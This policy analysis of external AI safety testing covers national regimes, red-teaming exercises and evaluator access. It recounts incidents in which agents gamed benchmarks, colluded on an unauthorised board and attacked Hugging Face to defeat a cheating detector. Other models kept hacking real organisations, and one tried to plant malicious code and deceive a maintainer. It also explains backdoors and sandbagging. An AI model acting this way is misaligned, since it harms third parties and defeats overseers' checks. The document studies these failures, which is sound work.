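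In September, National Technical Committee 260, which also produced the 2024 document, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that humans could lose control of the speed and direction of this improvement. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents. The framework is guidance, not law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

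More demanding tests exist outside the filing system. A research centre under the industry ministry is recruiting companies to help build a benchmark covering 31 risks, with automated stress testing and jailbreak attempts, according to the South China Morning Post's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has run safety evaluations since 2024 and invites companies to enter their models.

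ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and put two in its highest risk category and nine in the next. CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content 200% more often under attack. It did not name that model and anonymizes most of its results, so customers cannot use them to avoid the weakest products.

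Zhang Linghan, another scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, has said that China does not require regular red teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. China therefore requires companies to test whether a chatbot will say something forbidden, but largely leaves it to developers to look for dangerous capabilities.

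### Singapore's matchmaking

Singapore's government started from a different problem, which was how a bank or hospital that builds a product on someone else's language model can find out whether the product works. A safety test of the model alone does not show this. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how outsiders could test such products.

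The pilot brought together 17 organisations with applications to test and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Britain and Taiwan. Some organisations found their own tester, and the foundation matched the others with one. The tester could not be the organisation that had built or deployed the application, and it had to examine how the product behaved rather than whether the company had followed its procedures. All but one of the applications were already in use, some by a limited group.

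Each organisation decided which risks mattered to it. Most put inaccurate answers first, followed by breaches of their industry's rules and unsafe content. Testers used adversarial red teaming on seven of the 17 applications. The testing firm PRISM Eval tried thousands of times to get unsafe content from Changi Airport's chatbot. Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal assistant reveal confidential designs. AIDX wrote attacks for a Malaysian customer service chatbot that exploited local religious and racial sensitivities, which a standard set of English questions would probably have missed.

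The AI Verify Foundation advises organisations to work out which risks matter in their own setting before they run any tests, and to expect to create their own test data, since 13 of the 17 had serious difficulty finding suitable data. It also recommends checking the intermediate steps inside an application. Changi General Hospital used a language model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up care. The testing firm, Softserve, checked the recommendations. It also checked separately whether the model had extracted the right facts, then applied the medical guideline to those facts with ordinary software, so the hospital could see which stage had failed when a recommendation was wrong.

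Finally, the foundation advises that when one language model grades another, human experts should check the grader. Most testers used a model as the grader because people could not read enough answers. But a general measure of quality might give a high score to a summary of a colonoscopy report that leaves out the number of polyps, an omission that would lead a doctor to reject the summary immediately.

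Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers tried only a few hundred cases. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, another of the firms, writes in the report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but that figure is too low. If each prompt has a 0.01% chance of causing the failure, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − 0.9999^*n*, which is 3% for 300 prompts, 63% for 10,000 and 99.99% for about 92,000. Skilled attackers can improve on these odds because they do not choose prompts at random, which is a good reason to adversarially test any product where a rare failure could hurt someone.

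Singapore's government did not ask for access to the test results, so it learned how the firms worked but not how well the products performed. This probably made it easier to recruit companies. The pilot was contracted testing under the definitions used here, because the organisation under test chose the risks and kept the findings. It also provides little evidence about who should test the underlying models, because it dealt with products built on them. Participants wanted the next step to include common standards and a scheme for accrediting testers, which California is also trying to create.

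### Japan's advice and the G7 code

In October 2023, when Japan chaired the G7, the group published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" and mentions red teaming as one method. The EU's AI Act has "and/or" where the code has "and", so a developer that used only its own staff could satisfy the Act but not the code. However, the code does not define independence, and there is no penalty for failing to follow it.

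Japan's AI Safety Institute, a member of the international network of institutes, published a guide to red teaming in September 2024. The guide is for companies that develop or supply systems built on language models. It recommends that the team include people who know how to plan and carry out attacks, as well as experts in the field where the system will be used, such as doctors for a system that advises patients. Companies may bring in outsiders, but the guide does not require it. It recommends testing before release and again once the system is in use.

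This is close to the French ethics committee's advice of 2023 but gives much more practical detail. Japan's AI law of 2025 did not make it compulsory. The law lets the government investigate problems and give companies guidance, but does not provide for fines.

### South Korea's rule for very large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Much of it concerns "high-impact" uses of AI in ten fields, including health care, hiring, lending and nuclear power. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* criticises this approach because AI agents move between fields, and reports that companies had asked the government only about ten times whether their systems counted as high-impact.

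The criticism does not account for a separate duty on developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure that Biden's order and the Illinois law also use. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. They can do all of this work internally, and the duty does not specify adversarial testing. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which matters far less to a company that can afford to train such a model than the embarrassment of breaking the law.

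| Country | Who tests | Compulsory? | Before or after release? | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The company or an agency it hires, then the regulator | Yes, for services open to the public | Before, with a new company assessment after important updates | No; the regulator lists only the services it has accepted |
| Singapore (2025 pilot) | A specialist firm from outside the organisation | No | Mostly after | No; the foundation published general lessons and case studies |
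| Japan | The company's own team, with outsiders if it wishes; the G7 code asks for both | No | Both | The G7 code asks developers to report on their evaluations |
| South Korea | The developer | Risk assessment is compulsory for very large models; adversarial testing is not specified | Throughout the model's life | No; the developer reports to the ministry |

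## What does outside testing find, and do developers act on it?

The case for outside testing depends on outsiders finding problems that a developer's own staff miss, and on the developer then acting on them. Outsiders clearly find problems, but it is much harder to show that the staff had missed them, and most serious findings have no public record of a specific response.

Outsiders also do only a minority of the testing that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (also called model cards) and found that 68% were internal. Few outside evaluators were visible, and the same ones appeared in several developers' documents.

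### How often do companies respond?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined the second claim. The researchers gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers kept the 211 that gave bad test results for an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a possible hazard under developers' published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the criteria they had set in advance for significant risk.

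They then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. They counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the outside finding. The step also had to be proportionate to the risk. They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

This definition is strict, and a company that quietly repaired a fault would not meet it. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since describing a repair can show attackers where to look and admitting a fault can help people who sue them. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, but the public record would be the same. The study therefore concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that others can attribute and verify.

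The sample may also make companies look less responsive than they are, because it contains only published reports. Testers on good terms with a developer often report privately, as AISI did when it attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, and developers are probably more likely to act on those reports. Companies also had little time to respond to the newest findings in the sample. However, the 25 credited responses are based on companies' own statements that they acted, and the changes they describe may not have solved the problems.

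Governments did little with the findings either. The Belfer Center study found that 40 of the 211 affected policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the repair.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay from inside the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations are harmful because nobody has a sound account of how they lead to safety, and because they shift the burden of proof from companies to outsiders. Outsiders have to demonstrate a danger, and if they don't, a company can treat that as reassurance. The Belfer figures partly support the first complaint, since publishing a bad result evidently does not force a company to explain itself, but they don't show that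 the evaluations did harm. Most of the findings came from bodies with no power to demand an answer, so the figures support giving those bodies that power at least as strongly as they support the essay's case against evaluations.

### Four chatbots and a covert test

A test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) shows how hard it can be to match a developer's response to a finding. In spring 2026, GAO investigators secretly tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help them plan an attack. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a plot involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, all four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

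The four companies replied in writing, describing their work to strengthen safeguards. Such a general description would not meet the Belfer definition of a response. A specific reply would also have been difficult to recognise, because GAO withheld its methods and did not attribute its detailed findings to particular chatbots. This was a sensible precaution, but readers could not connect a later repair to the fault that prompted it.

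Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the chatbots, and GAO agreed. OpenAI raised a better objection by asking where the details in the plans had come from. The investigators had combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, then judged the plans largely viable. The harm a chatbot could do depends on what it adds to the information a determined person could find anyway. To measure that, GAO would need a second group of investigators to plan the same attacks without a chatbot.

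### What a large, varied group can find

Another argument for outside testers is that they differ from the people who build models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) lists three complaints about in-house red teams: they know too much about the system, they look for harms the developer has already named, and they are not diverse enough. The exercises described in the paper recruited members of the public to try to correct these problems.

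The first took place online in September and October 2024, as part of a NIST pilot called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models, trying to produce as many rule-breaking answers as possible in three scenarios:

- A meal planner should not give harmful advice about food.
- A travel adviser should not make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips.
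- A guide to films and television should not reveal spoilers.

These scenarios suited an open event because a volunteer needs no security clearance to look for spoilers, but they also meant the exercise could show very little about cyberattacks or biological weapons. In addition, when testers are asked for as many failures as possible, they do best by repeating a trick that works. The German proposal for a market in testing was meant to solve this problem by paying for novelty.

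The second exercise took place in person in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and computer security. The organisers chose the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online round and divided them into two teams. Four companies had applied to have their models or applications tested, all connected with office software. The testers looked for six kinds of risk drawn from NIST's guidance on generative AI, and then had to say how useful the guidance had been, which a developer's staff would rarely do for a regulator.

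Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, the organisation that ran the events, call the CAMLIS results scientifically significant and argue that the approach can work in most countries. But they don't count the successful attacks from either exercise, compare the volunteers with an internal team, or report whether any of the companies changed its product. Their paper shows that a public body can recruit hundreds of willing testers, but provides no evidence that these testers found anything the companies had missed. To find out, an organiser could give an internal team and a public group the same model for the same number of hours, then have judges compare the faults without knowing which group found them.

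The most promising result came from a third exercise, which Humane Intelligence ran with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in late 2024. Testers looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, and their attacks provided data for new benchmarks. A developer's staff in California would have struggled to write all of those tests. But the benchmarks will help only if developers use them and fix the problems they reveal.

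Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, place less weight on the number of faults. They see public exercises partly as a way for people to learn how the models fail while still making use of them. This is a real benefit, but a different one from making a model safer. They also argue that prompting a finished model is too narrow a form of testing, because the weakness can lie in an organisation's routines. Researchers have attributed disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to such routines.

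### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had a weakness of this kind before July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face without any human directing them to. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet when they should not have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. The company had therefore not acted on a warning that its own staff had seen. An outsider typing hostile questions into a chatbot would not have discovered this failure.

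After the attack, OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that work on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they saw over six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using.

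OpenAI provided better evidence because the outsiders pointed out gaps in what they had. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some they already had. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had written them, and from this estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. During the extra visit, they also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

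OpenAI did not pay for the inquiry, but it provided roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It chose the period the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on impossible tasks soon worked out the codes by other means. But they had read about the benchmark and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated.

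Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help one another. The attack was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its code, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

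OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. In it, the company calls cheating by looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the attack, but also says that, days after finding the right code, many agents continued because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis, but the difference affects the remedy. If the agents were looking for answers, a developer could hide the answers better. If they were trying to defeat a check for cheating, a stricter check might only encourage more elaborate deception, and training models to stop when a task is impossible would be more useful. OpenAI says it is expanding that training.

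OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but does not say how common refusals were. In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although some may have done so only briefly.

OpenAI's report covers causes that the outsiders had agreed not to investigate. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. It also says that its system for monitoring private reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check these claims, which matter more for preventing another attack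 than the agents' motives do. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm what the agents had done on its network and to other companies, according to a July notice from OpenAI (2026), but that is separate from these claims. OpenAI had METR's findings when it wrote its report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself had described a fuller kind of inquiry, in which investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. In this case, the investigators could do none of these things for the main model.

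The volume of evidence was another limitation. The researchers could not read 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, in six days, so they gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that about 5% of the attacking agents had also used. The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the inquiry "not exactly a complete study". This is fair, and the researchers had said much the same. The broad account of motives is still credible, because OpenAI reached a similar one with much greater access, but the detailed anecdotes deserve more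 caution.

OpenAI made substantial changes after the attack. It now requires monitoring of private reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards to the incident and to the abilities of its next model, Astra, and does not credit METR with any particular change. It had begun some of this work before METR published its report. METR's inquiry helped the public understand the attack better, but there is no evidence that it made OpenAI's models safer.

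### What would count as proof?

If an outside tester finds that a model will help someone build a weapon, and the developer announces a new safeguard a month later, the test may not have led to the safeguard, because the developer may already have found the problem. A developer could show what it already knew by giving a third party a sealed list of known faults before the test begins. Outsiders could have used such a list to check OpenAI's claim that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found.

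It also matters whether the safeguard works. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards, as OpenAI did for its o1 model. If a model helps with 60 of 100 dangerous requests before a safeguard is added and 5 afterwards, the safeguard works against most of these requests. New testers should try different ones, since a developer can teach a model to refuse the exact questions in a report.

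*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside evaluators mostly measure what a model does and seldom confirm a specific claim by the company. It attributes this partly to companies' vague statements about how well their safeguards work. For example, a tester can report that a safeguard failed after seven hours of attack, but can't tell whether it met the company's standard if the company never said how long it should last.

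The table compares how far the evidence goes in each case.

| Evidence | Did outsiders find problems? | Did the developer change something because of them? | Did anyone test the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center study | Yes, 179 of significant risk | Credited public response to 25 | Not part of the published count |
| NIST and CAMLIS exercises | The organisers say so, without figures | Not reported | Not reported |
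| GAO's covert test | Yes, in all four chatbots | General descriptions of work on safeguards | Not reported |
| METR's inquiry | Yes, about the agents' behaviour and motives | Many changes, none credited to METR | Not by METR |
| AISI's test of OpenAI's biological safeguards | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, by AISI |

The AISI case is the only one in which outside testers found a weakness, the developer fixed it and the testers attacked again. Most of what the public knows about it comes from OpenAI. The case is good evidence that outside testing can strengthen a safeguard. The other cases show that outside testing produces findings, and in some the developer may have acted on them. None of the five cases shows that fewer people were harmed as a result.

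Direct evidence that outside testing reduces serious incidents may never be available, because such incidents are too rare. If one in 20 model releases led to a serious incident and outside testing halved that risk, a standard statistical comparison would need about 900 tested and 900 untested releases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI has tested only a small fraction of that number. The comparison would also be biased if careful companies were more likely to invite outside testers, since their models might have been safer anyway.

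A smaller experiment could at least measure whether safeguards improve. A public institute that lacks the staff to test every model could pair similar models and choose one from each pair at random for a full outside test before release. Several months later, a different team would attack both models without knowing which had been tested, and record how long each safeguard lasted. Developers would have to agree to take part, and the institute would still want to test all of the most dangerous models. But 20 or 30 pairs might be enough to reveal a large effect, and the result would not depend on developers' accounts of why they had changed something.

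## How much access do outside testers need, and what does it risk?

Outside testers' chances of finding a dangerous fault depend partly on what the developer lets them see and do. A tester with an ordinary account and three days can miss a fault that the company's own engineers would find quickly. More access makes a test more reliable, but it also exposes trade secrets and takes up staff time. Another risk became clear in 2026, when models that were supposed to attack simulated networks attacked real organisations instead.

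### Access to the model, information and time

The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the term is vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make it more precise by distinguishing access to the model itself, information about the model, and the time allowed for the test.

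A tester with black-box access sends the model questions and reads its answers. Charnock and colleagues also include versions that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, the model's private reasoning, and the ability to switch off the filters around it, so a black-box tester can get much more access than a customer. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. The tester can retrain the model on chosen data and see how likely it is to produce each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester can also examine and change the calculations inside the model, and inspect its filters directly.

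Outside testers can use information about four subjects: the training data, the tools and instructions that the finished product will have, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. The developer can reveal more or less about each. For example, it might confirm only that its own test results do not contradict an outsider's findings, as OpenAI once did for METR. It could also explain its testing methods, or hand over full reports and transcripts, which would help the outsider judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test.

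Time limits how much access a tester can use. In one to three weeks, a team can run public benchmarks and try known ways of bypassing the safeguards, but it usually cannot design a new test or repeat one that failed for technical reasons. A developer that gives testers little time can partly compensate with deeper access, since a tester who sees the model's output probabilities needs fewer attempts to reach a reliable estimate. But a tester with three days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports, and even complete documentation is unlikely to reveal a fault that shows only in the model's internal workings.

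### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels and match each level to one of the Code's standards for appropriate access.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" methods |
| Access to the model | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Grey-box: also retraining on the tester's data, and word probabilities | White-box: also the model's internal calculations |
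| Information | An outline of the training data and internal results, with more detail on safeguards | Also the company's test methods and the product's settings | Also full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | A minor update or a low-risk model | A model much more capable than the last | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

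The levels give regulators and companies a common vocabulary, but how they correspond to the Code is the researchers' own interpretation. They warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. They also relied on public information, so some companies may already give testers more access than they have disclosed.

They think developers could offer Level 2 now, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Companies have already provided parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have shown the British and American institutes the scores their filters produced. Level 3 is more speculative, since the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private.

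Developers have not consistently reached even Level 1, so the "best practice" the Code asks for on this point goes beyond what they currently do. In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the minimum time.

### What black-box tests can miss

A black-box tester can judge only a model's answers to the questions someone thought to ask. Any test covers a tiny share of the possible inputs, so two competent teams that try different approaches may reach different conclusions.

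Some faults are particularly hard to find by prompting a model and reading its answers. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only in response to a specific trigger, such as an odd phrase, so a tester who never types the phrase won't see it. A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In both cases, a dangerous model can produce the same transcript as a safe one.

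Deeper access lets testers retrain a model, which can bring out abilities that its safety training had only hidden. This gives a better idea of the worst the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered models' internal workings and uncovered harmful behaviour that questions alone had missed. The white-box evidence comes from open models, so nobody knows how much the same methods would add for the largest closed ones. But there is no obvious reason why a closed model would be easier to judge from its answers alone.

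Even with full access, a tester would not know how a model will behave in the world. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to several acting together.

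According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most evaluators in December 2025 had only the access any customer has, while a select few got a model early or with special privileges. Some government institutes had seen private reasoning and internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained rare. Companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders test the new version. The terms of access were usually in confidential contracts, so readers of a published result might not know how much access the tester had.

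### An illustration: 500 attempts or 5,000

This example uses invented figures to show why limits on testing matter. Suppose each attempt to defeat a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*. The table assumes a team makes 100 attempts each business day.

| Attempts | Business days | Chance of at least one success | Chance that the tester reports no success |
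|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 39% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 50 | Over 99% | Under 1% |

A tester held to 500 attempts would therefore report, about six times out of ten, that a breakable safeguard had held. The report would be honest, but readers could easily read too much into it, because after 500 failures in a row the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.6%, or one attempt in 167. The tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Attackers have no such limit, and a thousand people trying five times each will make 5,000 attempts.

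The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, that the safeguard does not change during the test, and that the tester recognises a success. The first two assumptions are the least realistic. Skilled testers learn from near misses, so they may need far fewer than 5,000 attempts. But a team that keeps varying one bad idea could fail 5,000 times when a different idea would have worked at once.

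Better access can raise testers' chance of success on each attempt. Suppose that seeing how strongly a filter reacts to each request raises this chance from 0.1% to 1%. Testers would then have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, about the same as in 5,000 attempts without seeing the filter's reactions. If 5,000 attempts take ten weeks, a developer that could not wait that long would get an equally good test in one week.

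### Stolen secrets and dangerous knowledge

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A tester with the model's output probabilities can work out some details of its size and design, and one with white-box access might be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. An evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

Testers can examine a model's internal workings without having their own copy of it. They can send instructions to the developer's servers through a controlled interface, or work in the developer's offices, with accounts that expire and a log of everything they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this to a merger, in which a few people on the buyer's side read the other company's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

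Software that lets a tester run checks while both sides keep their secrets is less mature. Anthropic and AISI have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The precautions are therefore convincing for grey-box access and less so for white-box access to a company's best model. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. Volunteering is weak evidence for this, because a company can choose a level of access that has few drawbacks for itself.

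A good test can also produce dangerous documents. The transcript of a biology test may contain information that would help an attacker, and attackers can use a list of requests that got past a filter until the developer fixes the filter. A malicious tester could also use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Developers can remove details that do not affect the conclusions and restrict the most sensitive reports to evaluators with strong security. Testers will still remember the methods they learned, so developers also have to screen who does the testing.

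### Money, staff and release dates

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives rough estimates of the cost of outside scrutiny. A limited audit with some testing of the model, lasting a few weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous examination with the fullest access might cost several million dollars a year. At the Illinois audit's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a company's annual revenue, but a start-up would find it much harder to pay.

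Staff time may be harder to provide. Someone at the company has to set up secure access and answer the testers' questions, and the employees who know how may be busy with other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides do not have to negotiate everything from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a standard of this kind, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations.

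Twenty business days can also delay a release, and many tests are far shorter. The contractor Irregular, in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for a job that involves at least thousands of simulations. During a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one outsiders examined. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, became much better at AISI's hacking tests after a month of further training.

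Developers can reduce the delay by giving outside testers early versions of the model during training. The testers can then prepare their methods and repeat the most important tests on the final model. If those tests find something serious, the release will still be late, but testing before release is meant to allow for that.

### Too few skilled testers

Few people know how to test a frontier model well, and some of the work also requires expertise in a field such as biology or nuclear weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead organisation take responsibility for each audit and subcontract parts of it to specialists. A large accounting firm could work with a small AI testing company, for example. Recent employees of a developer could help with narrow technical questions, although this raises doubts about their independence.

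These arrangements would make better use of existing experts but would not add to their number. Requiring deep outside tests of every model too soon could therefore produce hurried work. A small pool also means several developers may depend on the same tester, so one mistake can affect them all, as happened in 2026.

### One contractor and four developers

Irregular runs simulated cyberattacks for developers before they release a model, with some of the model's usual safeguards turned off.

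In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. All six involved Irregular's test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

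Irregular supplied the environment, so it was best placed to contain the models. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Anthropic shared the responsibility because it was using the environment to test its own unreleased models. It acknowledges both companies could have checked the connections more carefully, monitored the tests as they ran, and read the records more thoroughly. Anthropic found all three incidents by the day after it began looking, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

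Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its targets were real and continued the attack, while a newer internal model stopped when it saw signs of this. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached a real website from the same environment. Meta confirmed a similar case to Fortune (2026) in early August. Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's containment and monitoring, and how it had authorised testing with weaker safeguards. Those questions are fair because, although Irregular made the immediate mistake, Meta had handed over a model that could break into real systems and should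 have checked what would contain it.

Google disclosed its case last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four developers in late July. Anthropic's early disclosure warned other testers, but the public did not learn until September how many developers the fault had affected.

Irregular attributes the later disclosures to the same problem as Anthropic's first incident. Irregular had invented a company name for a simulation without realising that it matched a real website, and some models went to that website. Anthropic's other two incidents arose in different scenarios, so a better name would not have prevented them, but all three involved the open connection.

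Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's figures imply a rate of about 1 in 23,500 runs. Events this rare still happen several times in 141,006 runs, and reviewers have to find them among records full of simulated attacks. Irregular says existing monitoring software is little help because it also flags the attacks the test is supposed to produce.

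### AISI's own accident

One of AISI's tests went wrong in the same month, and AISI alone was responsible for containment. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

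In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 was the model in 43 of the runs and went beyond its task in nine of them, or about one in five. That is far more often than in Irregular's tests, probably in part because AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. AISI wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would, but did not tell them what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude it could not finish the task within the rules. Other agents broke the rules even when their instructions were correct.

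AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August about the OpenAI model's part in the incident.

| Whose models | Who ran the test environment | Why the internet was accessible | Who discovered the problem |
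|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Irregular | By mistake | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's | Irregular | By mistake | Irregular told the developers after Anthropic's discovery |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's | AISI | AISI allowed it | AISI |

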